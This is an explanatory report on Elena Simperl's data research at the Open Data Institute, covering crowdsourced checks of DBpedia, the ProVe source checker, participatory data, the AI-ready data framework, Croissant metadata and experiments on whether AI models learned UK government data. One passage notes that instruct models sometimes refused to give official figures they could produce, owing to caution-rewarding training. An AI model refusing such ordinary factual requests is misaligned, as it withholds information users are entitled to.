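# Elena Simperl's research on data and AI at the Open Data Institute

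## Who is Elena Simperl, and how do knowledge graphs, crowdsourcing and public participation enter her work?

Elena Simperl is a computer scientist who studies how people and software build, check and share the data behind artificial intelligence (AI). She is Professor of Computer Science at King's College London and co-directs its AI institute. Since 2023 she has also been Director of Research at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that works on how organisations publish, share and govern data. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt founded the ODI in London in 2012.

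Simperl came to AI through knowledge engineering, which involves recording facts and the relations between them in a form computers can process. Most current AI systems instead learn patterns from many examples. When she moved from Germany to the University of Southampton in 2012, researchers had sophisticated methods for building stores of knowledge but too little data to put in them. According to King's College London's *Meet* profile, much of her later work grew out of that shortage. She began to study how to persuade organisations to open up their data and how to get people to contribute to collections that everyone can use.

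### The data-centric AI programme

Simperl leads a research programme on data-centric AI at the ODI, which launched it in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. AI engineers already used the term for work that tries to improve a system by improving its data. The ODI extends it to the whole "socio-technical data infrastructure of AI", meaning the datasets together with the tools, standards, working practices and communities around them. Its definition of a data problem therefore includes unclear licences and the loss of volunteer communities, as well as the mislabelled photographs covered by the engineers' definition.

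The programme has three aims:

1. *Make data AI-ready.* AI-ready data is data that developers and AI systems can find, interpret and lawfully use with little extra work. The ODI complains that many AI datasets are small, synthetic or unrepresentative, so that models do well on the available tests and worse on real problems. It also puts copyright, data protection and the rights of the workers who produce data under this aim.
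2. *Make AI data accessible and usable.* Most datasets come with poor documentation, and users struggle to tell what a dataset is for or where it fails. The general word for such documentation is metadata: information about a dataset, such as its origin, structure, licence and known gaps. Simperl co-chairs the group that develops Croissant, a metadata format for machine learning, according to King's College London's *Professor Elena Simperl* page. The ODI also wants safe access for start-ups and small firms, which often cannot get at useful data.
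3. *Make AI systems use data responsibly.* Here the ODI asks for better records of where training data came from, for licences that mean something in an AI setting, and for models that need less data in the first place.

A year later the ODI described all this as "doing the data work", a task that AI developers have tended to neglect. One worry in the launch text is that people may stop contributing to open datasets, and models would then learn increasingly from synthetic or poorer material. This bears directly on Simperl's earlier research, because the open dataset she has studied most closely depends on volunteers.

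### Knowledge graphs and Wikidata

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things. Each fact is a "triple" with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (London, capital of, United Kingdom). If the graph also contains (United Kingdom, member of, NATO), software can follow the chain from London to NATO without reading any text. When a search engine answers a question about a person or a company with a box of facts, it is usually drawing on a knowledge graph.

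Wikidata is a large public knowledge graph, a sister project of Wikipedia that supplies data for many of its fact boxes. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) also lists search engines, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and AI models among Wikidata's users. Anyone can edit it. Volunteers add or correct properties in an entry, such as a person's birthplace, and attach references. Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own article on London, whereas Wikidata has a single entry whose labels editors translate, as *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025) explains. As a group, bots (programs that edit automatically) make the most edits.

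Estimates of how many people edit Wikidata differ. Simperl speaks of 25,000 contributors working alongside hundreds of bots, while *CypherBench* (2024) reports over 42,000 editors in a single year and more than 2 billion edits since Wikidata began. The two headcounts probably use different definitions of an active editor, but both are small for such a widely used resource.

Simperl argues that knowledge graphs "ground" AI. She told King's College London that when a chatbot has access to facts that people have curated, its hallucinations (fluent but false statements) "start to disappear". Looking up a fact also takes far less computing than predicting it each time. She gave no measurements in that interview, and her argument depends on the graph being accurate. Two of her studies address accuracy, one by asking people to look for errors and the other by using software to check the references.

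### Experts and paid workers look for errors in DBpedia

DBpedia is a knowledge graph that software extracts from Wikipedia, often with mistakes. *Crowdsourcing Linked Data Quality Assessment* (Acosta, Zaveri and colleagues, 2013) tested whether crowdsourcing could find those mistakes. Simperl was the third of its six authors. Crowdsourcing means dividing a task among many people, paid or volunteer, and combining their answers.

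The team chose three common kinds of error. The first was a wrong or incomplete value. For the children's book *Firewing*, for example, DBpedia had kept only "978" from a thirteen-digit ISBN. The second was a wrong data type, such as a year stored as a plain number. The third was a link to a web page unrelated to the subject.

Two crowds then checked the data in turn. For three weeks, 58 specialists in this kind of data competed for a tablet computer worth 300 euros. Each picked an entry, went through its triples one by one, ticked those that looked wrong and named the type of error. They covered 521 entries, containing 24,560 triples by the paper's estimate, and flagged 1,512 triples. After removing duplicates and some unusable cases, the researchers passed 1,073 of these to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous workers do small tasks for small payments.

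The workers needed no knowledge of databases. For a suspect value, the screen showed the DBpedia entry beside the corresponding line from Wikipedia and asked whether DBpedia was correct. For a link, it showed previews of the two pages. Workers could answer "correct", "incorrect", "I don't know" or "data doesn't make sense", and they weren't told that an expert had already judged the triple wrong. Five people judged each triple, and the majority answer was accepted. Eighty workers finished the task in four days.

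Two of the researchers also checked all 1,073 triples to create an answer key. The table shows the precision the paper reports against that key. Precision normally means the share of the triples a group called wrong that really were wrong.

| Type of error | Triples | Experts | Workers, first answer | Workers, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete value | 509 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
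| Wrong data type | 341 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Wrong link | 223 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The experts did better where the task called for technical knowledge. When DBpedia had stored a birth date of 1933 as a "number", the experts saw that the type should have been a date, but most workers accepted "number" as correct. Majority voting made the workers' results slightly worse because they shared the same misunderstanding. If "number" counts as a correct type for a year, the workers' majority score rises to 0.82.

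The workers were good at side-by-side comparison. DBpedia contained 52 values that looked absurd but matched Wikipedia exactly, such as a programming language "influenced by" a question mark. The experts marked all 52 as wrong, while the workers, who could see the Wikipedia line, marked 50 as correct. The experts' score on links surprised the researchers, who suspect that people in the contest did not open the second page. The experts' mistakes included rejecting 95 correct links to Freebase, another knowledge graph.

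The workers' "precision", though, appears to be the share of real errors they recognised. Experts had flagged every triple in the sample, so their correct calls give the number of real errors, which is 282 for data types and 34 for links. For data types, the paper reports 134 true positives and 148 false positives for the workers. These add up to 282, but only 59 triples of that type were sound, so there cannot have been 148 false positives. The link figures, 32 and 2, likewise add up to 34. If so, the 0.94 for links rests on 34 cases, and it is unclear how many of the 189 sound links the workers cleared.

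Workers received four cents for a batch of five triples, and five workers judged each batch, so the whole job cost $43. Sending them everything the experts had looked through would have cost over $1,000. However, the workers never saw any errors the experts had overlooked.

That gap led to a second round of work, reported in *Detecting Linked Data Quality Issues via Crowdsourcing* (Acosta, Zaveri and colleagues, 2016), in which paid workers also did the initial search and other workers checked their finds. This worked better than a single pass by workers and was a usable substitute when no experts were available. Having experts search and workers check was still likely to give the best results. Its precision was around 0.9 on the two error types where experts alone had scored much lower, though it did not beat the experts in every case. Automatic tools caught entries that broke the graph's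 own rules but missed many that were factually wrong. The team did not ask the crowd to repair errors because most came from the extraction software, and it made more sense to fix them there.

### ProVe: does the source support the fact?

DBpedia can be compared with Wikipedia. Wikidata has no such source text, and its facts rely on references from across the web. More than a billion of its triples, over 70% of the total, have at least one reference, and editors have neither the time nor the motivation to check them by hand. Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl built *ProVe* (Provenance Verification) to automate a first check. It takes a triple and the web page cited for it and estimates, in four steps, whether the page supports the triple.

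1. *Turn the triple into a sentence.* A language model called T5, which the researchers had trained on examples of triples and matching sentences, writes the fact out in English. This is harder than joining up the labels. "John – child – Paul" does not reveal which of the two is the parent, so an editor can swap in the alternative label "has child".
2. *Extract the text of the page.* The program loads the page, strips out code and menus and splits the rest into sentences. It also keeps every pair of neighbouring sentences, since a page may name a person in one sentence and give the birthplace of "she" in the next.
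3. *Pick the relevant passages.* A second language model, BERT, gives each passage a relevance score between −1 and 1. The five highest-scoring passages that do not overlap become the evidence.
4. *Judge the evidence.* Another BERT model assigns each passage three probabilities, which add up to 1: that it supports the fact, that it refutes it, or that it does not contain enough information. A final classifier combines these probabilities with the relevance scores and passage lengths into one verdict on the page. The researchers also tried simpler rules, such as accepting a page if any single passage supported the fact. The classifier did better.

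For the test, the team drew 416 pairs of facts and sources from a March 2022 copy of Wikidata, choosing sources from many websites so that a few popular sites would not dominate. They left out PDFs, pages in languages other than English and sites that software can query directly. Crowdworkers, paid at rates based on double the US minimum wage, judged the individual passages, and the researchers judged the whole pages. ProVe correctly determined whether a page supported its fact 79.4% of the time. When the supporting pages stated the fact in ordinary prose, accuracy rose to 87.5%.

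The first of those numbers is less impressive than it sounds, because most Wikidata references do support their facts. The paper counts 158 that do and 25 that do not. A program that always answered "supported" would score 86%, and HybridFC, a rival system, scored 86.3%, apparently by doing so. A fairer measure is the macro-averaged F1 score, which gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. ProVe scored 57.4% on it overall and 82.9% on plain prose, so it is useful on pages that state the fact outright and unreliable elsewhere. It also had help, because only 62.6% of the generated sentences were good enough at the first attempt. The researchers repaired most of the rest by choosing another label, and corrected 7.6% by hand.

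ProVe is designed to judge whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A page can support a false claim, so Wikidata's editors remain responsible for choosing trustworthy sources. A fact can also be correct even when no text can be found to support it. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) examined known facts that had been deleted from knowledge graphs and that software had correctly restored. Even an exhaustive search found no text to verify between 76% and 96% of them. An editor who deleted every fact that a checker could not confirm would therefore remove a lot of correct data.

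BERT and T5 are old models by now, and ProVe dates from just before chatbots took over this kind of work. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, to do the checking, and keeps a complete trace of the process. ProVe has nonetheless continued as a service. Its code page, from King's Knowledge Graph Lab, describes a version that works through Wikidata in the background, taking the most viewed entries, lists that users supply and entries picked at random.

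### Generative AI and the volunteers

The volunteers' role changes once a model can write facts as well as check them. *Knowledge Prompting* (Koutsiana, 2024), a King's study, used a hackathon and interviews to examine how people who build knowledge graphs work with LLMs. Participants expected to work faster but to have more trouble judging the quality of the results, which was already the difficult part of the job.

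Wikipedia has had software-generated articles for years. Reeves and Simperl (2025) note in *Machines in the Margins* that software generated more than half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions, and that a single user generated over a million articles, of disputed quality, in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Earlier reviews had covered the bots already running on Wikipedia, while Reeves and Simperl reviewed systems that researchers have proposed. They searched five databases and narrowed 4,909 results to 51 peer-reviewed studies of automatic content generation. For each system, they recorded what it wrote, what material it drew on and how its makers tested it, including whether any human editors saw the output. In their view, editors cannot yet use LLMs to write articles "effectively and responsibly", and Wikipedia's policy strongly discourages it.

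A less contentious use of AI leaves the writing to people. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, tested in ten languages, that points editors to claims in need of a citation. Simperl is now leading a four-year project on how generative AI could help the smaller Wikipedias, most of which, she says, "don't have enough contributors". The project covers creating datasets, the community's part in auditing the AI systems, and how to keep people involved when their trust in AI varies widely.

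### Participatory data

The ODI's work on participatory data concerns the difference between helping decide what goes into a knowledge graph, as Wikidata editors do, and only answering set questions, as Mechanical Turk workers do. The term covers arrangements that give people a say in how organisations collect, use or share data that describes or affects them. The ODI runs the programme with the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, and works with King's on it.

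The ODI surveyed the UK for the programme in *Where is participatory data now*, which its *Elena Simperl* page lists among her content. The survey finds participation at three levels. People can help make or maintain the data itself, as in a project on air pollution in Reading. They can help run an organisation that holds data; the Liverpool Civic Data Cooperative, for instance, involves the public in decisions about access to health records. Or they can influence the rules, as citizens' juries did on data sharing during the Covid-19 pandemic.

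The ODI promotes participation, but it agrees with Aapti that participation "remains marginal" and finds many of the examples experimental. It says only that the impact of participation is hard to establish. It also warns of "participation washing", where an organisation consults people for appearances and carries on as before. The usual measure of participation is Arnstein's ladder, which runs from token gestures at the bottom to real power at the top.

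Two cases that the ODI presented at an expert event in October 2024 fall at quite different points on such a scale. Common Voice is a collection of recorded speech run by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers read sentences aloud, listen to each other's recordings and vote on whether the words match. This gives them real influence over what the dataset contains, and speakers of a language that commercial firms ignore can build a collection for it. They have very little influence over how the recordings are used, because Mozilla publishes them for anyone to use and volunteers have no vote on which companies train on their voices.

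Patients don't shape the data in INSIGHT, a repository of eye scans that researchers use to train AI models, because the scans come from ordinary medical care. Instead, a participatory panel helps decide who gets access to them. This is potentially a stronger power than shaping the data, since it applies to each new use. How strong depends on whether the panel can refuse applicants or only advise, which the ODI's short account doesn't specify.

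There is little evidence in either case that participation changed anything. Common Voice would not exist without the data its volunteers produced, but the ODI does not compare the quality of that data with what a paid collection would have produced. For INSIGHT, it cites no application that the panel turned down or altered. A framework that the ODI developed with Aapti defines success as impact on the lives of the people taking part. It lists factors that may contribute to success, from funding and incentives to the political climate, but does not measure how much each one matters. The best-measured benefit of involving outsiders still comes from the DBpedia experiment, whose workers earned four cents a batch and had no say in how the data was used. They correctly accepted 50 of the 52 odd-looking values that experts had wrongly marked as errors.

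## What makes a dataset ready for AI, and how should it be documented?

The DBpedia and Wikidata studies found wrong facts, but an AI developer also needs to know what each column of a dataset means, which groups are missing, whether the licence allows training, and what has changed since the last release. In spring 2025 the ODI turned these needs into a checklist for data publishers. Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues (2026) explain the checklist and try it out in *An actionable framework for AI-ready data*. Simperl is the third of the paper's four authors, and the ODI's co-founder Nigel Shadbolt is the fourth. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* cites the framework when defining AI-ready data.

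### From FAIR to a checklist

The FAIR principles of 2016, the best-known guidance on publishing data, are that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data and software) and reusable. According to Majithia and colleagues, AI practitioners mostly regard these as good aims that leave publishers to work out the steps themselves. FAIR also lacks specific guidance on bias, formats that suit machine learning, and tracking changes to a dataset. The team also criticises newer frameworks, because some measure how ready a dataset is without offering guidance on how to improve it, and the practical ones tend to cover a single area, such as biomedicine or government.

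The ODI team based its 13 criteria for AI-ready data on a literature review, interviews with five experts and more than a decade of ODI work. Five interviews is a small base, and the paper seldom links a criterion to the evidence behind it. The three groups of criteria cover the properties of the dataset, its metadata, and the infrastructure around it. Several criteria add practical detail to the FAIR principles. For instance, FAIR data should have a clear licence, and the ODI tells publishers to put the licence in a separate metadata field with a link to the full text.

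### Three datasets and their verdicts

The team applied the criteria to three datasets that differ greatly in kind:

- *Re-LAION-2B* is a collection of captioned images from the web. It comes from a cleaned-up version of LAION-5B, which the image generator Stable Diffusion learned from. The non-profit LAION withdrew the original after researchers found illegal content in it.
- *The human insulin entry in the Protein Data Bank* describes the structure of one protein. The bank has collected such structures for half a century, and they served as training data for AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning AI model that predicts protein shapes.
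- *ERA5* is an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940, produced by a European forecasting centre. Several leading AI weather models trained on it.

| Criterion | What the publisher should do | Re-LAION-2B | Insulin | ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dataset properties* | | | | |
| Standards | Use the field's usual codes and conventions | Met | Met | Met |
| Consistency | Avoid writing "USA" in one row and "United States" in another | Met | Met | Met |
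| Imbalance | Make clear which groups or sources dominate | Met | Partly | Met |
| De-identification | Remove or mask personal details | Not met | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| File format | Offer files that need little conversion | Met | Partly | Met |
| *Metadata* | | | | |
| Machine-readable format | Use a standard that software can read | Partly | Partly | Met |
| Attachment | Deliver the metadata together with the data | Not met | Met | Met |
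| Technical details | Give size, structure, summary statistics and known gaps | Partly | Met | Met |
| Supply chain | Record where the data came from and how it changed | Partly | Partly | Met |
| Legal and social context | State the licence and any limits on use | Met | Partly | Met |
| *Infrastructure* | | | | |
| Portal | Let people search and preview the data online | Met | Met | Met |
| API | Let software request the data directly | Met | Met | Met |
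| Version control | Label each version and keep a history | Met | Met | Met |
| *Verdict* | | Not AI-ready | AI-ready | AI-ready |

ERA5's verdict is straightforward because it meets all 12 criteria that apply to it. The other two verdicts are harder to explain. Re-LAION-2B meets eight criteria, partly meets three and fails two. The insulin entry meets seven and partly meets five, yet it passes. Majithia and colleagues give no rule for turning ratings into a verdict. If a met criterion earned one point and a partly met one half a point, both datasets would score 9.5, out of 13 for Re-LAION-2B and out of 12 for insulin.

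All three verdicts would fit a rule that one outright failure disqualifies a dataset. But the team also calls readiness "a spectrum, not a binary state" and encourages publishers to improve one thing at a time, which is hard to reconcile with a strict pass mark. The team's stated reason for failing Re-LAION-2B is that developers get too little metadata to make responsible decisions. Its page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, has no README file or data card (a short description of a dataset). LAION has already explained its methods in blog posts and papers, so it could fix much of this by copying that material to the page. The images would still contain faces and licence plates, which LAION's clean-up did not specifically address. That looks like the more serious failure for someone deciding whether to train on them, but the team leaves it out of the overall assessment.

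The individual ratings are also debatable. Re-LAION-2B is rated "met" and the insulin entry "partly met", although neither comes with a summary of its imbalances and users could work them out for either. The team does not report whether a second assessor would have given the same ratings. The checklist is therefore more useful for finding what to fix in a dataset than for deciding whether it passes.

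Majithia and colleagues conclude from the cases that AI-readiness can "dramatically increase" the value of data. The cases can't show this, because nobody compared a dataset's use before and after it was improved. All three datasets were already known to be important to AI when they were chosen, and even the one that failed is derived from the training data of one of the best-known image generators.

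### Governance, and a version for companies

In December 2025 the Open Data Institute added governance as a fourth group, after feedback from users and a project on AI in UK local councils. Publishers should now also write their data policies in a form that software can apply, name the people responsible for a dataset, publish a contact for reporting problems, and explain how to get access and how long it takes.

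The ODI debated whether the framework should define *responsible* governance and decided against it, partly because different groups mean different things by the word. The framework instead covers what a user needs to know before using the data. A publisher can therefore meet the four new criteria with access rules that are clear but unfair. None of the criteria requires a publisher to give the people described in the data a say in its use, which is the purpose of the ODI's own work on participatory data.

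The Open Data Institute (ODI) has also produced a version for companies' internal data, with 21 recommendations based on a comparison of 23 publications, eight interviews and its own experience. This work was part of the Interchange for Data and Enterprise AI (IDEA), a programme whose founding sponsor is the business software company SAP. When the partnership began in March 2026, The Letter Two's *Why SAP Is Partnering With the Nonprofit* (2026) suggested that customers might suspect SAP of writing rules to suit itself. The ODI promises open standards that no single vendor controls, and a steering committee will set research priorities. But the programme is due to compare ways of organising company data, including one called a data fabric, and an SAP executive already calls setting up a "business data fabric" a critical next step for companies in the ODI's announcement of the partnership.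 The research will be more convincing if the ODI is willing to reach conclusions that go against SAP's preference.

### Croissant

For machine-readable metadata, the framework points publishers to Croissant, the format whose working group Simperl co-chairs with Omar Benjelloun of Google. The group is part of the industry consortium MLCommons. Contributors come from companies such as Meta, Hugging Face and Bayer, and from NASA and several universities.

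Researchers had already proposed good ways of documenting datasets, such as *Datasheets for Datasets*, a set of questions for a dataset's creators to answer. The answers were mostly ordinary prose, with no fixed structure that a program could rely on. Developers also had to work out afresh how the files in each new dataset fitted together. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, a paper that Simperl co-wrote, present a format meant to solve both problems. A Croissant record is a text file that describes the data and leaves the data itself unchanged. It has four layers:

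1. *Dataset metadata* covers the name, description, licence and so on. Most of these terms come from Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their content to search engines.
2. *Resources* lists the files, or sets of files, that make up the dataset.
3. *Structure* describes the records and fields inside those files and where to find each one.
4. *Semantics* adds what a machine-learning program needs to know about their meaning, such as which images are for training and which for testing, or which field holds the label that a model should learn to predict.

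This shortened record, adapted from a sample in MLCommons' *Croissant* documentation, describes a table with a column of ages:

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "people",
  "license": "https://creativecommons.org/licenses/by/4.0/",
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "people.csv",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv"
  }],
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
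    "field": [{
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "name": "age",
      "dataType": "sc:Integer",
      "source": {
        "fileObject": {"@id": "people.csv"},
        "extract": {"column": "age"}
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

The prefix "sc" marks terms from Schema.org, and "cr" marks terms that Croissant adds. With this record, a program can open "people.csv" and read the "age" column as whole numbers. Croissant can also describe more complicated datasets, such as PASS, which keeps its images in an archive and their locations in a separate table. The PASS record specifies how to match the two using a code in each image's file name.

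Akhtar and colleagues tested whether people could use the format by asking nine volunteers to fill in 16 fields for ten popular datasets, with three volunteers per dataset. In 25 of the 30 records, the volunteer thought that Croissant captured the important information. But all nine came from Croissant's own community, so the study doesn't show how well outsiders would do. Even these volunteers often confused a dataset's creator with its publisher.

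Croissant leaves the data itself unchanged, so large repositories such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML could add it with little effort. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, while the Open Data Institute puts the number above 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. The ODI has also helped to add Croissant to CKAN, open-source software that many data portals run on, so that portals can generate the records themselves. These totals reflect how widely repositories support the format, but they are a poor measure of how well anyone has documented the data. Majithia and colleagues failed Re-LAION-2B for lack of metadata even though it has a Croissant record, which Hugging Face generated automatically.

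#### Responsible AI and version 1.1

Automatic records can describe a dataset's files and columns but not how people made the data. An extension called Croissant-RAI has fields for that. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, including Simperl, 2024) sets out the five uses it was designed for: tracing a dataset's life cycle, describing how people or software labelled it, documenting participation, assessing safety and fairness, and checking legal compliance. For example, a publisher can record who labelled the data or which personal details it contains. Wikidata is one of the paper's examples of participation. Knowing how a community built a dataset helps users judge its biases.

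Version 1.1 of Croissant, published in January 2026, lets publishers record in more detail where data comes from. They can now link a dataset, a file or even a single value to its source and to the person or program responsible. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) includes an example in which a program labelled a set of images, which a developer would want to know before trusting the labels. Publishers can also link a column to an outside definition, such as Wikidata's entry for "city", and attach standard tags for conditions such as "non-commercial use".

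An AI agent that reads a tag will stop only if its developers have built it to do so, and the Croissant specification leaves it to users of a record to interpret terms from outside vocabularies. MLCommons therefore exaggerates when it says the tags make Croissant an "active enforcer of data governance". Websites already list what automated visitors may collect in a file called robots.txt, but Majithia and colleagues point out that some web scrapers ignore it.

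### What ten open datasets lacked

The Open Data Institute (2025) assessed how much of this is already in place in ten well-known open datasets, drawn from a collection of case studies it had built with Microsoft. They included AlphaFold's database of protein structures, the speech collection Common Voice and data on the medicines that the National Health Service (NHS) prescribes in England. Only CommonCorpus, a huge body of text for training language models, used a format such as Croissant. CommonCorpus is on Hugging Face, so the platform may have contributed more to its metadata record than the publisher did.

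Publishers also often mentioned different versions of a dataset but rarely kept a full version history, which is needed to be sure of retraining a model on the same data. Many did not document how uncertain their figures were, though Google's map of buildings is an exception and gives confidence scores. Rules on access and use usually existed only as documents for people to read.

Some datasets also had no API. The ODI's evidence that users want one comes from the NHS prescribing data, whose API handled 6.3 million calls in 2023, compared with 300,000 manual downloads. Demand for API access is clearly high, but the 21-to-1 ratio may overstate it, since a program can make many calls to gather what a person gets in one download.

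The ODI picked these datasets from a collection about the impact of open data, so missing metadata had evidently not stopped people from using them. It may have slowed them down, or put off others who don't appear in case studies, but the ODI did not measure either effect. It cites research in which fully documented datasets had more downloads, but that could equally be because publishers document popular datasets more thoroughly.

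### Is documentation too expensive?

Good documentation takes staff time, and a publisher may see little return on it. The ODI argues that the leading datasets reached this standard without "a huge investment" and that the real barrier is organisational, but it gives no cost figures to support this. Some evidence suggests otherwise. In surveys after the 2025 acceptance decisions at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, 16% of authors in the datasets track reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting their data and generating Croissant files. In 2026, NeurIPS made Croissant's responsible-AI metadata compulsory for dataset submissions.

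These figures come from *CroissantMiner*, in which Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could do the work instead. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text of 602 papers about datasets and had it fill in 30 Croissant fields for each, ten basic ones and 20 on responsible AI. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers with relevant experience checked the answers against the text, with at least three people checking each answer. The volunteers judged the answer fully correct in 83.4% of their ratings. Of the ratings that identified a fault, 43% were for incomplete answers, 19.5% were for answers that belonged in another field, and 9.7% (about 1.6% of all ratings) were for answers the model had made up.

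Arda and colleagues then used the corrected answers to score other models on 88 of the papers. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 out of 1, including partial credit, and cost about 13 cents a paper. Splitting the work into several steps or among several AI agents gave worse results with every model they tried this with, and usually cost more. These systems were more likely to leave a field blank even though the paper contained the answer.

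The 0.709 figure is probably a better guide to unsupervised use than the 83.4%, because the volunteers were shown an answer to judge, which may have made them more likely to accept it. They also disagreed about what "publisher" means, a term that had confused Croissant's volunteers two years earlier, so some of the apparent errors reflect vague definitions. Stronger models released since the study may well do better.

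Claude Sonnet 4.6's low scores on the licence (0.42) and on personal and sensitive information (0.53) matter more than the average. Only 22 of the 88 papers stated a licence, and the scoring penalised models that supplied one when the paper didn't. A wrong licence can be worse than a blank, because a developer might rely on it and use the data unlawfully. A first draft costs 13 cents, so a publisher can afford to have a person check these fields.

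A model can't extract information that a paper leaves out. On average the papers contained the information for 19 of the 30 fields, and fewer than a quarter gave the data collection period. Such facts are easiest to record when the people who know them are publishing the data. Partridge and Day (2026), in *PSDI Project Shows How Physical Sciences Data Can Be Made Ready*, describe a British project that tried this with six collections, from microscope images to crystal structures, using Croissant. Researchers could supply much of the information as they uploaded their files, and the project built an AI tool to help fill in the records. Reorganising data for a particular machine-learning task still required specialists. Partridge and Day expect that the routine part of the work need not add much to researchers' workload, but they don't report how many hours it took.

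## Can AI models find and use UK government data?

Documenting data for AI is worthwhile only if AI systems use the data. Since 2024, Simperl and her colleagues at the ODI have tested whether they use data from two UK government sources. The website gov.uk explains rules and services, such as who can claim a benefit, in plain English. The portal data.gov.uk lists datasets, mostly downloadable tables of numbers.

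An AI model may have learned a fact from either source during training, or it may look the fact up when a user asks. The ODI's earlier experiments test what models have learned. Its more recent work on dataset search and a prototype data library tests their ability to look facts up, which matters more now that chatbots can search the web.

### Making models forget government web pages

AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, so *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (Majithia and Simperl, 2024) looks for traces of government sources in AI models' answers. The ideal experiment would be to train the same model with and without government websites and compare the two, but that costs too much, and outsiders don't have the training data. Majithia and Simperl instead made five small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families "forget" 20 government web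 pages on welfare, 11 of them about Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes.

The technique, called unlearning, runs training in reverse. Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Unlearning raises the loss on the target pages, step by step, while holding it roughly steady on other, "safe" text:

$$L(\theta_{t+1}; X_{\text{target}}) > L(\theta_t; X_{\text{target}})$$

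$$L(\theta_{t+1}; X_{\text{safe}}) \approx L(\theta_t; X_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta_t$ is the model after step $t$. The safe text came from a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law, and the process ran for 1,000 steps.

Before and after unlearning, each model answered 18 questions whose answers were on the 20 pages, such as who qualifies for Universal Credit if they have children. Majithia compared the answers with the pages and counted wrong, missing and invented facts. These knowledge errors rose by 42.6% on average, while the models' grammar and formatting barely got worse. One Llama model correctly explained how Child Benefit interacts with Universal Credit before unlearning, but afterwards described an interaction with older benefits that Universal Credit replaces.

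The damage varied by question. Answers about mental health support for veterans did not get worse, while answers about students claiming Universal Credit got much worse. To find out why, the researchers checked how many of the first ten non-government results in a Google search could answer each question. When more of them could, unlearning did less damage. They conclude that government websites matter most to AI models on subjects that few other sites cover.

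The experiment doesn't quite show this. Raising the loss on a sentence about Child Benefit could suppress the model's knowledge of the fact itself, even if that knowledge came from a charity or a newspaper rather than the government. The pattern in the search results fits either explanation, because a fact that appears many times in the training data is probably harder to erase, whoever published it. A useful comparison would have been to unlearn 20 pages from advice charities on the same subjects and see whether errors rose as much.

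The study also used only one control question, about welfare in the United States. The models still answered it, but that doesn't rule out wider damage to their knowledge of British benefits. Majithia graded all 190 answers alone, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which ones came after unlearning.

### Recalling statistics from data.gov.uk

The second experiment tested whether models could reproduce figures from five datasets on data.gov.uk. The datasets covered smoke alarms, stop and search, injuries to rail workers, deaths linked to air pollution, and farm costs. The researchers used the same three model families, each in two versions.

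A "base" model continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it a statement that broke off just before a number, such as the rate at which police stopped and searched Black people in 2020/21, and checked whether it supplied the official figure, in this case 52.6 per 1,000. They phrased each prompt in four ways, one of which imitated a data file. They tried each phrasing with no examples, with one, and with five, using figures for earlier years as the examples.

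An "instruct" model has had further training to follow instructions as a chatbot does, so the researchers asked it a direct question. It sometimes refused to answer. This training also rewards caution, so the model may refuse even when it could produce the number. The paper therefore counts refusals separately.

Testing the twelve prompts and one direct question on five datasets and three model families took 195 attempts. Five produced the right figure, according to Simperl's slides for a talk in Bristol, *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI* (2026). All five appear to concern the share of English households with a working smoke alarm. That share changes slowly, so a model could guess it from the figures for earlier years in some of the prompts.

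Majithia and Simperl conclude that data.gov.uk "is not a data provider for AI", which is too strong. As controls, they asked the models for the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK population, two widely reported figures that do not come from the portal. Only Llama recalled them. The failures of Gemma and Qwen on the portal's data are therefore weak evidence of where their training data came from, as Majithia and Simperl partly concede. A model may also fail to recall a number it saw in training, since a figure in a table may occur only once in the training data. The models also missed the air pollution figure, which had appeared outside government publications.

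The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all of them are now more than two years old. OpenMined, a non-profit that works on access to private data, nevertheless described the experiments as run on "frontier LLMs". The experiments do show that small models of that period were a poor source of exact official statistics.

### Answering citizens' questions

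*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a larger study also based on gov.uk, introduced a set of 22,066 questions with expected answers, on subjects from passports to employment. Simperl is one of the paper's eight authors. An AI model, Qwen 2.5, wrote the questions and answers from 2,781 gov.uk pages. The team had it imitate the style of real requests for advice, mostly from Reddit, and invented a person to ask each question, with an age, education and income. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-answer pairs, but the paper doesn't report how many of the expected answers were correct.

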